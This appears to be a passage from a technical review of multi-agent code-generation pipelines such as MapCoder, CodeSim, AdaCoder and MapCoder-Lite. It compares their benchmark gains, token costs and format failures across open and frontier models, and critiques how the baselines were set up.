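On HumanEval the overlap is smaller. The hidden tests sometimes repeat the visible examples, which affects every pipeline that runs those examples. The effect is probably small, because MapCoder's score improved by only 1.5% when Islam and colleagues gave it five more correct examples per task from HumanEval-ET.

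### Many drafts, one submission

Even with clean tests, pass@1 favours a pipeline over a direct prompt, because the pipeline can discard failures before it submits. Suppose a model writes independent drafts, each correct with probability p, and submits the first one that passes the visible tests. A correct draft always passes, and a wrong one passes with probability f. After at most n drafts, the chance of submitting a correct program is

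$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)f}\left[1 - \big((1-p)(1-f)\big)^n\right]$$

With p = 0.5, f = 0.2 and n = 5, this gives 82%, compared with 50% for one draft. This gain involves no planning, repair or division of work. More drafts can't raise the score above 83%, because some wrong programs pass the visible tests. The real benefit is smaller, since drafts for the same task tend to fail together.

CodeT, a 2022 method, shows how much selecting among candidate programs can improve results. It has Codex write many programs and tests, runs the programs on the tests, and picks a program that agrees with the others. In the comparison by Dong and colleagues, CodeT raised Codex from 47.0% to 65.8% on HumanEval and from 58.1% to 67.7% on MBPP. The HumanEval gain of 18.8 points is larger than the 17.1 points that their own pipeline added to GPT-3.5.

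To test whether Self-Collaboration's gain comes just from repeated revision, Dong and colleagues told ChatGPT "Please improve this code" up to ten times. Its HumanEval score fell slightly, from 57.3% to 55.5%, and they conclude that revision alone doesn't explain the gain. But this control never runs a test or chooses between drafts, so it doesn't show what ChatGPT would have scored with several fresh attempts and a way to choose among them.

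The pass@k results of Jiang and colleagues give an upper limit for such a filter.

| Prompt for Codex, HumanEval | Pass@1 | Pass@5 | Pass@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 48.1% | 64.7% | 75.0% |
| Chain-of-thought | 53.9% | 63.5% | 68.6% |
| Self-Planning | 60.3% | 70.5% | 76.3% |

Chain-of-thought beats the direct prompt with one draft but does worse with five or ten. Jiang and colleagues think detailed reasoning steps make the drafts more alike. Self-Planning's lead over the direct prompt also falls, from 12.2 points with one draft to 1.3 with ten, so a better prompt matters less when a system can generate many drafts.

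MapCoder passes a partial version of this check on CodeContests. With GPT-4, five direct attempts solved 18.8% of problems when the hidden tests picked the best one, while MapCoder solved 28.5% with one submission. With ChatGPT, the figures were 11.2% and 12.7%, so extra attempts could account for most of MapCoder's gain there. The comparison still favors MapCoder, which can write a dozen or more programs per problem. Experiments at equal token budgets, such as those by Olausson and colleagues, remove that kind of advantage.

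### What the gains cost in tokens

Islam and colleagues report tokens per problem for both MapCoder and a direct prompt. Dividing the extra tokens by the extra share of problems solved gives the number of extra tokens used for each additional solution. The table shows this figure for GPT-4.

| Benchmark | Direct | MapCoder | Gain in points | Extra tokens per additional problem solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
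| HumanEval | 430 | 12,750 | 13.8 | 89,000 |
| MBPP | 570 | 4,960 | 2.0 | 220,000 |
| APPS | 820 | 31,800 | 9.3 | 333,000 |
| xCodeEval | 850 | 23,450 | 13.2 | 171,000 |
| CodeContests | 1,110 | 38,700 | 16.4 | 229,000 |

HumanEval seems to need the fewest tokens per additional solution only because its baseline is weak. Measured against GPT-4 Turbo's 87.1% score with direct prompting, each additional solution takes about 181,000 tokens, in the same range as the contest problems. Those tokens are more useful on contest problems, since a programmer can easily solve HumanEval tasks by hand.

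Single prompts that plan first use far fewer tokens than multi-agent pipelines. Jiang and colleagues measured 172 tokens per HumanEval task for a direct prompt, counting input and output. Self-Planning used about 2,000 with eight worked examples and 625 with one. It gained 12.2 points with eight examples and 5.1 with one, and the text of the examples accounted for most of the difference in token use.

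Huang and colleagues compare the token use of five pipelines with GPT-4 but don't state whether their figures are for one task or a whole benchmark.

| Pipeline | Tokens, HumanEval | Tokens, MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| AgentCoder | 56,900 | 66,300 |
| Self-Collaboration | 74,300 | 89,200 |
| MetaGPT | 138,200 | 206,500 |
| AgentVerse | 149,200 | 193,600 |
| ChatDev | 183,700 | 259,300 |

The token figures don't make sense either as totals for all 164 HumanEval tasks or as counts per task. If they are totals, AgentCoder wrote about 350 tokens per task, which is less than the one reply from the programmer agent that the paper prints as an example. If they are per task, MetaGPT needed 138,200 tokens for one short function, over four times the 31,255 that its developers report for a complete small application.

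The ranking is more believable than the amounts. Zhu and colleagues ran three of the original pipelines on HumanEval with six open models. AgentCoder used 9,600 to 13,200 tokens per task, Self-Collaboration used 18,300 to 27,900, and MapCoder used 19,700 to 29,900, while a direct prompt used about 1,000.

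## Do the gains hold on smaller open models?

Most of these pipelines showed their gains on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. Zhu and colleagues ran four of them (AgentCoder, MapCoder, Self-Collaboration and INTERVENOR) on six open models with between 1.3 and 34 billion parameters. Three are CodeLlama-Python models, which Meta trained further on Python code, and three are DeepSeek-Coder models that DeepSeek trained to follow instructions. The researchers used the pipeline developers' published code with default settings.

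### INTERVENOR: one role explains the error, another fixes it

*INTERVENOR* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses two model roles. The Code Learner writes a program and an interpreter runs it. If the program fails, the Code Teacher reads it and the error message, then writes a short explanation with a repair plan, which the learner follows. The loop stops when the program passes or after five repairs. In one task, a function must write a number in binary with "db" at each end. The teacher writes that the code doesn't handle 0 and should return "db0db" for it.

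With GPT-3.5, INTERVENOR raised the HumanEval score from 60.3% to 75.6%. When the learner received only the raw error message, without the teacher's note, it reached 69.5% after three repairs, so the teacher's note helped solve about ten more tasks.

The gain almost disappeared with small models. With CodeLlama-7B as both teacher and learner, the score rose from 32.3% to 32.9% after one repair, a gain of one task. A GPT-3.5 teacher raised the CodeLlama-7B learner from 32.3% to 36.6%. With the roles reversed, GPT-3.5 gained slightly more, rising from 60.3% to 65.2%. Good advice seems to help little when a model can't carry it out, and some of GPT-3.5's gain probably comes from having a second attempt.

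### Four pipelines on six models

The table gives the HumanEval scores that Zhu and colleagues measured.

| Base model | Direct | MapCoder | INTERVENOR | AgentCoder | Self-Collaboration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-Python 7B | 32.7% | 52.4% | 40.9% | 31.7% | 31.7% |
| CodeLlama-Python 13B | 36.7% | 59.1% | 48.2% | 36.0% | 41.5% |
| CodeLlama-Python 34B | 43.7% | 73.8% | 56.1% | 48.2% | 44.5% |
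| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | 49.4% | 60.4% | 53.0% | 34.1% | 42.1% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 58.5% | 67.7% | 67.7% | 60.4% | 40.9% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 64.6% | 67.7% | 67.1% | 47.0% | 45.1% |

MapCoder and INTERVENOR helped every model, while AgentCoder and Self-Collaboration made results worse on average. The next table adds MBPP. The relative changes are the averages Zhu and colleagues report over all six models, and the other columns give each family's average change in percentage points.

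| Pipeline | HumanEval, relative | CodeLlama | DeepSeek | MBPP, relative | CodeLlama | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MapCoder | +38.9% | +24.1 | +7.7 | +6.8% | +14.7 | −10.1 |
| INTERVENOR | +18.6% | +10.7 | +5.1 | +3.9% | +5.9 | −2.3 |
| AgentCoder | −8.3% | +0.9 | −10.4 | −18.5% | −4.6 | −14.3 |
| Self-Collaboration | −10.6% | +1.5 | −14.8 | −15.3% | −6.7 | −9.2 |

The results behind the averages differ by model family. MapCoder's average gain of 6.8% on MBPP comes from large gains for all three CodeLlama models and losses for all three DeepSeek models.

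The CodeLlama gains are also somewhat inflated. The direct HumanEval scores they are measured against are identical to the ten-run averages in an earlier study by some of the same researchers, *Fixing Function-Level Code Generation Errors for Foundation Large Language Models* (Wen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024). Those averages are 15% to 19% below the published scores of 38.4%, 43.3% and 53.7%, which Wen and colleagues attribute to numerical precision. Against the published scores, MapCoder gains 14 to 20 points instead of 20 to 30, INTERVENOR gains 2 to 5 points, and the other two pipelines score lower on every CodeLlama model. That comparison may understate the gains, because the pipelines presumably ran on hardware with the same limitation. Small differences mean little in either comparison, since CodeLlama-Python-13B's score ranged from 31.7% to 40.2% over the ten runs.

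The pipelines that helped all run tests that come with the task. AgentCoder relies on generated tests and Self-Collaboration on a simulated tester. Weak models are bad at both writing and simulating tests, which probably explains part of the losses. But AgentCoder gained 2 points with DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B and lost 18 with the 33B version, which should write better tests. A problem with extracting code from the larger model's replies would better explain that difference.

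All four pipelines used far more tokens than a direct prompt. On HumanEval, the extra tokens came to 10 times the direct amount for AgentCoder, 11 times for INTERVENOR, 21 times for Self-Collaboration and 23 times for MapCoder. On MBPP, MapCoder's extra tokens came to 31 times the direct amount. MapCoder took between 5 and 18 minutes per HumanEval task on a server with four graphics cards, while a direct prompt took at most a minute and a half. With the tokens MapCoder used per task, a direct prompt could generate about 24 programs, but the study has no baseline that does this.

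The number of attempts seems to matter a great deal. With only one plan, MapCoder scored below the direct prompt on CodeLlama-Python-7B and DeepSeek-Coder 33B, so its whole gain on those models came from trying more plans.

### Repairs that changed little

Zhu and colleagues read 1,859 pairs of failed programs and their unsuccessful revisions to find out why extra rounds of repair helped so little.

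| Result of the repair | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Program identical to the old one | 326 | 17.5% |
| Program changed, error message identical | 428 | 23.0% |
| Message changed, type of error the same | 281 | 15.1% |
| Function left empty | 91 | 4.9% |
| Anything else, such as a new type of error | 733 | 39.4% |

They count identical programs, identical messages and empty functions as abnormal, and these make up 45.5% of the pairs. The figure covers only failed repairs, so it doesn't measure how often repair succeeds, and it probably overstates how often the models did nothing. HumanEval's tests are mostly bare Python assertions, which give an empty message when they fail, so two programs that are wrong in quite different ways can produce identical messages. The identical programs and empty functions are firmer evidence, and together they make up 22% of the pairs.

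Identical revisions also fit what Verma found with small Qwen models, which often rewrote the same program when the prompt contained it.

### Architecture or size?

Zhu and colleagues conclude that the effect of a pipeline depends on the base model's architecture, not its size or coding ability. Two model families are too few to support this. The families also differ in training data, instruction tuning and starting scores. Every CodeLlama model starts below every DeepSeek model, so the experiment can't separate the effect of family from the effect of ability.

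MapCoder removed 29% to 53% of the CodeLlama models' failures but only 9% to 22% of the DeepSeek models'. Because the DeepSeek models gained less even relative to their room for improvement, a simple ceiling effect doesn't explain the split.

The claim about size is weaker still. Averaged over the four pipelines, the relative gain on HumanEval rose from 19.9% for CodeLlama 7B to 26.0% for 13B and 27.3% for 34B. Only the DeepSeek models show no trend, with changes of −4.0%, +1.0% and −12.3%.

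Dong and colleagues tested Self-Collaboration on two model families with the same architecture, Llama 2 and CodeLlama, which Meta built by training Llama 2 further on code. CodeLlama-7B gained more than Llama2-7B, the 34B CodeLlama gained more than the 7B, and instruction-tuned versions generally gained more than the originals. However, Dong and colleagues seem to have used the pipeline only on tasks that the single model found hard, so they couldn't have detected losses on tasks it would have solved alone. They also report that gains from Self-Collaboration begin at around 7 billion parameters. That threshold doesn't hold for MapCoder, which added 11 points with the 1.3B DeepSeek model.

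### AdaCoder: try first, plan after a failure

The results led Zhu and colleagues to design AdaCoder, which drops model-written repairs. It works in two phases:

1. The model writes a program from the task alone, and a script runs it on the visible tests. If it passes, AdaCoder submits it.
2. If it fails, a second script applies fixed rules to clean up the program, and AdaCoder tests it again. If it still fails, the model receives the task and the error message and writes a new plan. It then writes a new program from that plan, and the cycle repeats up to five times.

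Wen and colleagues based their repair rules on 12,837 errors from 14 models on HumanEval. About 64% were failed assertions, mostly wrong answers, and 23% were undefined names. They judged that a script could safely fix three causes of error without understanding the task. The script makes indentation consistent. It deletes lines from the end of the file until the code compiles, because many models keep writing extra functions until they hit the length limit partway through one. It also adds missing imports. In one HumanEval task, a model's program correctly used a function from Python's `functools` library to compute a product, but crashed because the model hadn't imported the library. The script fixed 17.1% of all the errors, more than the model-based debugger LDB, and took about 11.5 milliseconds per program.

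The planning step handles logic errors. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, the function should return the largest prime factor of a number. After the cleanup, the program runs but returns 5 instead of 29. The model receives the error and plans a loop that keeps dividing the number by its factors. According to the printed prompts, neither the planning call nor the coding call includes the failed program. Each round is therefore a fresh attempt with a hint, which avoids the anchoring that Verma describes.

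With the six open models, AdaCoder scored 63.4% to 90.9% on HumanEval and beat MapCoder on all of them. It used about 3,700 tokens per task, compared with 25,000 for MapCoder. That is about a sevenfold saving here, but Zhu and colleagues report a twelvefold one because they compare only the tokens added to a direct prompt. AdaCoder also scored 68.4% to 81.4% on MBPP, but those scores are less reliable because Zhu and colleagues don't mention keeping MBPP's scoring tests out of the loop.

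### Where AdaCoder's gain comes from

Zhu and colleagues also tested AdaCoder without the cleanup script, without the planning step, and without either. They compare these versions with the full AdaCoder, but comparing them with the direct prompt is more informative.

| Base model | Direct | No cleanup, no plans | Cleanup only | Plans only | Full AdaCoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-Python 7B | 32.7% | 41.5% | 48.8% | 58.5% | 63.4% |
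| CodeLlama-Python 13B | 36.7% | 53.7% | 56.7% | 64.6% | 72.0% |
| CodeLlama-Python 34B | 43.7% | 57.9% | 64.6% | 72.0% | 81.1% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | 49.4% | 54.3% | 62.2% | 70.1% | 76.8% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 58.5% | 57.9% | 72.6% | 79.3% | 86.0% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 64.6% | 61.6% | 74.4% | 70.7% | 90.9% |
| Average | 47.6% | 54.5% | 63.2% | 69.2% | 78.4% |

Without the plans or the cleanup script, AdaCoder has only a coding prompt and a test script, yet it scores 7 points above the direct prompt on average. The cleanup script, which repairs formatting, adds another 9 points, and the plans add the last 15. About half of AdaCoder's 31-point gain therefore comes from the prompt, the way the system extracts code, perhaps some retries, and the cleanup script, rather than from planning.

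The plans may not account for all of the 15-point gain seen when they are added, either. Each plan comes with another attempt and another test run, and Zhu and colleagues don't specify whether the version without plans gets the same number of retries. If it doesn't, the fair control would clean up each program and start again from the task, with no plan and no error message.

The breakdown by family also undercuts the conclusion about architecture. Once the cleanup is in place, planning adds 15.4 points for the CodeLlama models and 14.8 for the DeepSeek ones. In the earlier steps, however, the CodeLlama models gain 13 points from AdaCoder's basic setup and 6 from the cleanup, while the DeepSeek models gain almost nothing from the setup and 12 points from the cleanup. For DeepSeek-Coder 33B, removing the cleanup lowers the score by 20 points, to below that of the 6.7B model. The apparent difference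 in how well the two families work in a team may largely be a difference in how their output breaks.

### Small models and rigid formats

In the original MapCoder paper, Islam and colleagues report that Mistral-7B scored 27.3% on HumanEval with a direct prompt, 45.5% with chain-of-thought and 57.6% with MapCoder. On HumanEval-ET the scores were 27.3%, 42.4% and 48.5%. None of these percentages is possible with the full 164 tasks in each benchmark, but all of them fit a sample of 33. If that was the sample, MapCoder solved 19 HumanEval tasks, four more than chain-of-thought and ten more than the direct prompt. The gain over a direct prompt is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

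Islam and colleagues tested CodeSim on open models but left MapCoder out of the comparison because these models often failed to produce output in the format MapCoder requires. CodeSim, which has simpler prompts, raised HumanEval scores from 64.0% to 82.9% with Gemma2-9B, from 42.1% to 79.9% with Llama 3.1 8B and from 20.7% to 75.0% with Mixtral 8x7B.

The baselines again look unreliable. Chain-of-thought prompting cut Gemma's score from 64.0% to 31.7% and more than doubled Mixtral's, and changes that large suggest problems extracting code from the replies. In Arimbur's runs, generating five independent programs per task with Llama 3.1 8B also reached 79.9%, though that method allows five tries per task and CodeSim submits only one program.

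Prajapati and Mohite (2026), in *Two Calls Beat Five Agents*, tested how the format of messages between roles affects results. Their pipeline has five roles (refiner, planner, worker, checker and judge) and runs on a compressed copy of Qwen2.5-7B. The roles pass each other JSON, a data format with strict punctuation, in one version and plain text in the other. On grade-school maths problems, the JSON version solved 45.0%, the plain-text version 82.0% and a direct prompt 75.0%. On HumanEval, the scores were 56.0%, 81.7% and 96.3% respectively. They estimate that the model wrote malformed JSON 30% to 40% of the time, after which the next role received a mixture of fragments and stray reasoning.

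The effect of the format is probably real, but its size on code is unclear. The JSON version ran on only 50 HumanEval tasks because each took about 15 minutes, and the plain-text version also used rewritten role prompts. The direct score is surprisingly high. Qwen-3 8B, a newer model, scored 83.5% with chain-of-thought prompting in Xu and colleagues' experiments, so the scoring here may have been lenient.

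In a second experiment, Prajapati and Mohite asked the model to check its own program and always print the final function. The model fixed four programs and broke 51, lowering its HumanEval score from 95.1% to 66.5%. With a prompt that didn't force a rewrite, it fixed two and broke none.

### MapCoder-Lite: training a small model for each role

Small models that fail at the roles can be trained for them. In *MapCoder-Lite*, Lee, Cho and Choi (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B for the roles in MapCoder. They first ran the unmodified pipeline on contest problems and found failures in every role. The retrieval agent left out or misplaced the XML tags that must mark each part of its reply, and it often named the wrong algorithm. The planning agent missed key steps, the coding agent misread the input format, and the debugging agent repeatedly returned code with the same bug.

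Ordinary training data contains problems and solutions but no plans or debugging sessions, so Lee and colleagues had to generate their own. For the retrieval agent, they ran the whole pipeline with two larger models, Qwen2.5-32B and DeepSeek-V3, and kept the retrieval step only if the final program passed every test. For the debugging agent, they had the 7B model plan and write the code and a large model repair the failures, then kept the repairs that worked.

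They collected planning and coding examples differently, because the 7B model tended to copy the look of a large model's answer without the reasoning. The 7B model first attempted each problem itself. If it failed, DeepSeek-V3 read the entire record, judged which role caused the failure and wrote feedback for that role. The 7B model then redid that step. If the new program passed, its plan and code went into the training set without the feedback, which isn't available when the system is in use. The training set had about 1,100 examples each for planning and coding, 2,300 for retrieval and 4,200 for debugging.

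Training four copies of the model would have quadrupled the memory needed. Lee and colleagues instead used LoRA, which freezes the model and trains a small set of added weights, called an adapter. Each adapter has about 20 million weights, compared with the model's 7.6 billion, and the system switches adapters when it changes roles. Without the debugging stage, the system solved 22.6% of the xCodeEval problems with adapters and 18.9% with full retraining. Full retraining fitted the training examples more closely but did worse on new ones. In the next table, format failures are replies that the pipeline couldn't read.

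| Benchmark (problems) | Direct | MapCoder | Format failures | MapCoder-Lite | Format failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xCodeEval (106) | 18.9% | 13.2% | 29 | 28.3% | 0 |
| APPS (150) | 4.0% | 6.0% | 30 | 8.0% | 0 |
| CodeContests (165) | 1.2% | 6.1% | 59 | 13.3% | 0 |
| HumanEval (164) | not reported | 70.7% | 14 | 82.9% | 1 |
| MBPP (397) | not reported | 67.5% | 68 | 84.6% | 0 |

On xCodeEval, MapCoder-Lite matched the unmodified pipeline running on Qwen2.5-14B, and the 32B model reached 33.0%.

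Format failures can explain most of the gap between the untrained pipeline and the direct prompt. If each of the 29 format failures on xCodeEval left one problem unsolved, MapCoder solved 14 of the remaining 77, or 18%, about the same as the direct prompt. Adding only the retrieval and planning adapters raised the score from 13.2% to 26.4% and removed every format failure. Adding the coding and debugging adapters as well solved only two more problems.

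The rise from 18.9% to 28.3% is harder to interpret because MapCoder-Lite was trained on thousands of examples built on solved problems, while the direct prompt goes to a model without that training. None of the reported experiments trains a single-prompt version of Qwen2.5-7B on the same solutions, so it's unclear how much of the ten-problem gain comes from dividing the work into roles rather than from the training.

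### Why the coding model did worse

Lee and colleagues also built the pipeline on Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a version of the same model specialised for code. Before training, it solved 8.5% of the xCodeEval problems, against 13.2% for the general model, and had 44 format failures instead of 29. Using it only for the coding role lowered the score from 13.2% to 10.4%. After training, the pipeline scored 18.9% with the coding model in all four roles and 28.3% with the general one. Putting the coding model in any single role lowered the score by 4 to 7 points.

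They attribute this to the general model's broader reasoning and its ability to adapt to different roles. This is plausible because three of the four roles require reading and writing a lot of English, and the format failures are consistent with it. But the comparison of the trained models also favours the general model because it wrote the planning and coding examples. Its adapters learned from text in its own style, while the coding model had to imitate another model, and the coding model fit the training data less closely in every role. A fairer test would collect a new set of examples from the coding model.

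### MapCoder-Lite on other small models

The method also helped models outside the Qwen2.5 family. Llama 3.1 8B solved 6.6% of the xCodeEval problems with a direct prompt and none with plain MapCoder, where Lee and colleagues counted 94 format failures. After training, it reached 16.0%. The instruction-tuned CodeLlama-7B improved only from 0.9% to 2.8% on xCodeEval, but from 11.0% to 45.1% on HumanEval.

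That 11.0% is far below the 52.4% that Zhu and colleagues got on HumanEval from the same pipeline with CodeLlama-Python-7B, a close relative. The Python model's extra training may account for some of the difference, but 41 points is a lot for two models of the same size. The two setups may also have handled unreadable replies differently, for example by passing on the raw text in one case and stopping in the other. A published MapCoder score for a small model therefore partly depends on how the surrounding code handles replies it can't parse.

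The pipeline also failed with Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model that is better at contest problems than Qwen2.5-7B. Qwen3-4B solved 22.6% of the xCodeEval problems with a direct prompt and 26.4% when it could reason before answering. With MapCoder without its debugging stage, it solved 3.8%, and training the remaining three roles raised that to 30.2%. The trained pipeline solved four more problems than the untrained model did when it reasoned before answering.

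## Do the gains hold on stronger and reasoning models?

Qwen3-4B's failure inside MapCoder may have more to do with its small size than with its reasoning. On larger models, gains on HumanEval have shrunk to a few tasks, but gains on new contest problems are still large, at least when the model does little reasoning of its own before it answers.

### New contest problems

In *You Don't Need Public Tests to Generate Correct Code*, Silva and Perera (2026) ran CodeSim, the successor to MapCoder, with GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash. They used 80 LiveCodeBench problems published after March 2025, after the models' training data ends, so neither model could have memorised the solutions. The table gives averages over three runs.

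| Method | GPT-5-mini | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt | 40.8% | 60.4% |
| Direct prompt, examples removed from the task | 46.3% | 62.9% |
| CodeSim | 64.2% | 74.6% |
| DryRUN | 67.5% | 69.6% |

CodeSim solved about 19 more problems than the ordinary direct prompt with GPT-5-mini and 11 more with Gemini 3 Flash, removing 40% and 36% of the failures. The direct scores are a little uncertain because they rose when Silva and Perera replaced the worked examples in each task with a description of the input and output formats. Against those higher scores, CodeSim's lead is 14 problems with GPT-5-mini and 9 with Gemini 3 Flash.

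DryRUN is Silva and Perera's own pipeline, and it never runs any code. The model writes a plan, revises it twice, and then writes a program. In each of two rounds, it then invents an input, traces the program on it, updates the plan and rewrites the code. A final model call cleans up the result. DryRUN and CodeSim are too close to rank, since CodeSim's score with GPT-5-mini varied by about six problems from run to run. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, though, DryRUN solved 6 of the 18 easy problems and CodeSim solved 13.

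GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash can reason at length before answering, but Silva and Perera set their reasoning effort to "minimal", so the results apply to reasoning models with most of the reasoning switched off. A breakdown of DryRUN with GPT-5-mini on the 37 hard problems shows why this matters.

| Version | Solved |
|---|---|
| Direct prompt | 27.9% |
| One plan, then code | 43.2% |
| Plan revised twice | 48.6% |
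| Two rounds of tracing added | 49.5% |
| Final tidying added (full DryRUN) | 53.2% |

Writing a single plan accounts for 15 of the 25 points. On HumanEval, planning prompts did not improve the results of ChatGPT or GPT-4o. The plan probably substitutes for the reasoning that the minimal setting suppresses, so a model allowed to reason freely might gain much less from it.

CodeSim also wrote about 22,100 output tokens per problem, against 900 for a direct prompt. With that many tokens, GPT-5-mini could have written 24 programs or reasoned for a long time about one. Silva and Perera tested neither, so the size of the gain at equal token use is unknown.

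They argue that CodeSim would do better if it relied less on visible tests. On the hard problems, it submitted more programs that passed the visible tests but failed the hidden ones than any other method, which they call the overconfidence gap. But any pipeline that repairs its code until the visible tests pass will turn some programs that fail the visible tests into programs that pass them and still fail the hidden ones. A pipeline can therefore have a large gap and still solve more problems overall, as CodeSim did with Gemini 3 Flash.

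### Two generations of models on four benchmarks

Chen, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-LLM Orchestration for High-Quality Code Generation*, ran MapCoder and CodeSim on GPT-4o and, in a later revision, on the 2026 model GPT-5.6 Luna. They used four benchmarks:

- HumanEval-X, the HumanEval tasks in Python, Java, C++, Go and Rust
- EffiBench-X, 336 contest problems in the same five languages, with strict time and memory limits
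- BigCodeBench, 1,140 Python tasks that call on 139 libraries
- a sample of 1,000 APPS problems

The pipelines were compared with PerfCodeGen, which writes a program, repairs it at most once using a failed test, and then tries to make it faster. For the first two benchmarks, the table shows averages over the five languages.

| Benchmark | GPT-4o: direct | PerfCodeGen | MapCoder | CodeSim | Luna: PerfCodeGen | MapCoder | CodeSim |
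|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval-X | 78.7% | 85.1% | 84.8% | 89.8% | 94.3% | 96.5% | 96.2% |
| EffiBench-X | 49.1% | 52.4% | 63.9% | 68.3% | 92.3% | 97.4% | 96.7% |
| BigCodeBench | 56.6% | 59.0% | 66.1% | 64.7% | 65.4% | 71.1% | 69.6% |
| APPS | 48.9% | 49.1% | 55.1% | 52.4% | 55.1% | 88.7% | 88.4% |

GPT-4o already scored 95.1% on HumanEval in Python with a direct prompt, and neither pipeline improved on that. CodeSim tied it, and MapCoder solved three fewer tasks. The gains came from the other languages, above all Java, where CodeSim raised GPT-4o's score from 59.8% with a direct prompt to 91.5%. Java alone accounts for more than half of CodeSim's average gain on HumanEval-X. Other models of the same generation scored 86% to 91% in Java with a direct prompt, so GPT-4o may have had a formatting problem in its Java answers that a repair loop could fix.

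Luna outperforms GPT-4o, so it had less room to improve. Luna solved 93.8% of HumanEval-X with a direct prompt, and MapCoder added 2.7 points, or 22 of 820 tasks. On BigCodeBench, where Luna still fails often, MapCoder solved 66 more tasks than PerfCodeGen. MapCoder had about 17% fewer failures than PerfCodeGen on that benchmark with both GPT-4o and Luna.

The 34-point gain on APPS is hard to believe. PerfCodeGen scored between 70% and 88% with each of the four other 2026 models, including Qwen3.5-27B, which did worse than Luna on HumanEval-X. Its score of 55.1% with Luna suggests that something went wrong when the APPS test harness ran Luna's programs. MapCoder may have worked around the fault by making many attempts, in which case the gain is little evidence that planning or division of work helps.

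With Luna on Python tasks, MapCoder generated 8 to 13 times as many tokens as PerfCodeGen. Chen, Qi and colleagues don't report Luna's results on the three harder benchmarks with one direct prompt or several.

Their own system, PerfOrch, had the highest or joint highest score in every setting, including 82.1% on BigCodeBench with the newer models. It sends each stage to whichever of five models did best at that stage in earlier tests. But PerfOrch appears to check each program on the full scoring tests and try the next model if the program fails. If so, its scores are closer to pass@k across several models than to pass@1, and they can't be compared with MapCoder's.

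### HumanEval with GPT-4o and o1-mini

In November 2024, Wang, Sun and colleagues made the first careful attempt to repeat the older results on a reasoning model, in *Do Advanced Language Models Eliminate the Need for Prompt Engineering*. They ran the published code of AgentCoder, Self-Collaboration and LDB, a debugger that shows a model the values of its program's variables. They changed only the base model, to GPT-4o and to o1-mini, an early OpenAI reasoning model. Each score is an average of three runs on HumanEval's 164 tasks.

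| Method | GPT-4o | Extra tasks solved | Failures removed | o1-mini | Extra tasks solved | Failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 90.4% | – | – | 93.9% | – | – |
| Chain-of-thought | 91.5% | 2 | 11% | 94.1% | 0 | 3% |
| AgentCoder | 96.3% | 10 | 61% | 95.1% | 2 | 20% |
| Self-Collaboration | 90.9% | 1 | 5% | 95.7% | 3 | 30% |
| LDB | 94.5% | 7 | 43% | 96.3% | 4 | 39% |

GPT-4o fails about 16 tasks with a direct prompt and o1-mini fails 10. All the differences among methods on o1-mini amount to four tasks. OpenAI doesn't allow users to ask o1-mini for its reasoning, so for the chain-of-thought row Wang and colleagues gave it reasoning written by GPT-4o, which made no significant difference.

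Even the four tasks may overstate what the pipelines did, because a repair loop can fix a badly formatted answer as easily as a badly reasoned one. The usual extraction script couldn't process nearly 40% of o1-mini's wrong answers to the direct prompt, often because the model had rewritten code it was supposed to leave alone. GPT-4o had no such failures. If all of o1-mini's unprocessed programs were otherwise correct, a better script would raise its direct score to about 96%, level with LDB.

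GPT-4o with AgentCoder solved four more tasks than o1-mini alone and generated fewer tokens (615 per task, against about 1,560 for o1-mini, including its reasoning). Running the pipelines on o1-mini roughly doubled or tripled its token count, and LDB raised the time per task from 10 seconds to 39.

### The loop or the wording?

Wang and colleagues then removed the feedback and the repair rounds from each pipeline and kept the prompts.

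| Pipeline | GPT-4o: with loop | Without | Tasks lost | o1-mini: with loop | Without | Tasks lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentCoder | 96.3% | 87.8% | 14 | 95.1% | 89.6% | 9 |
| Self-Collaboration | 90.9% | 90.2% | 1 | 95.7% | 94.1% | 3 |
| LDB | 94.5% | 91.5% | 5 | 96.3% | 94.4% | 3 |

Without the loop, every pipeline scored within about a point of the direct prompt or well below it. With AgentCoder's prompts alone, GPT-4o solved four fewer tasks and o1-mini seven fewer. Wang and colleagues conclude that the wording of the prompts matters little and that the gain comes from the results of running the code.

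There is good reason to expect test runs to remain useful for stronger models even as role descriptions and worked plans become less so. A role description or plan only rearranges information already in the task, so it becomes redundant as models get better at working out a method themselves. A test run adds a fact that the model could otherwise only predict, such as the value a function actually returns.

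However, the experiment doesn't isolate that fact, because removing the loop also removes every extra attempt. Verma's experiments with small models showed that a fresh attempt can help more than a repair with feedback. A version that told the model only to try again would separate the effect of feedback from that of extra attempts. Self-Collaboration also fits the conclusion poorly, since the only feedback it loses without the loop is a simulated test report. AgentCoder ran from its developers' code, so the doubt about whether its executor sees the scoring tests applies here as well.

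Their results on translating programs from Java to Python show that the feedback also has to be correct. With one example in the prompt, o1-mini translated 95.4% of functions correctly. UniTrans, which has the model write the tests, lowered that to 90.8%. LostinTransl, which repairs the code against the dataset's own tests, raised it to 97.8%, but the same tests also determine the score. Wang and colleagues checked by hand and found that the generated tests sometimes misrepresented the original program.

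o1-mini solved HumanEval task 129, which GPT-4o failed both on its own and inside the Self-Collaboration and LDB pipelines. Each number appears once in the task's grid, and the function must return the smallest possible sequence of values along a path of k cells. A path may revisit cells, so for a 3 × 3 grid numbered 1 to 9 in order and k = 3, the answer is 1, 2, 1. GPT-4o's program searched through the paths, whose number grows exponentially with k, and timed out. After ten steps of reasoning, o1-mini chose dynamic programming instead. GPT-4o could learn from the failed run that its program was slow, but not which algorithm to use.

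Task 132 is to decide whether a string of square brackets contains a nested pair, possibly with other brackets in between. An easy mistake is to count open brackets and return True at the first closing bracket inside two open ones, which accepts "[[]" even though it has only one closing bracket. Prompting o1-mini directly was the only setup that solved the task, after 32 steps and 35 seconds. Inside AgentCoder and Self-Collaboration, o1-mini missed special cases.

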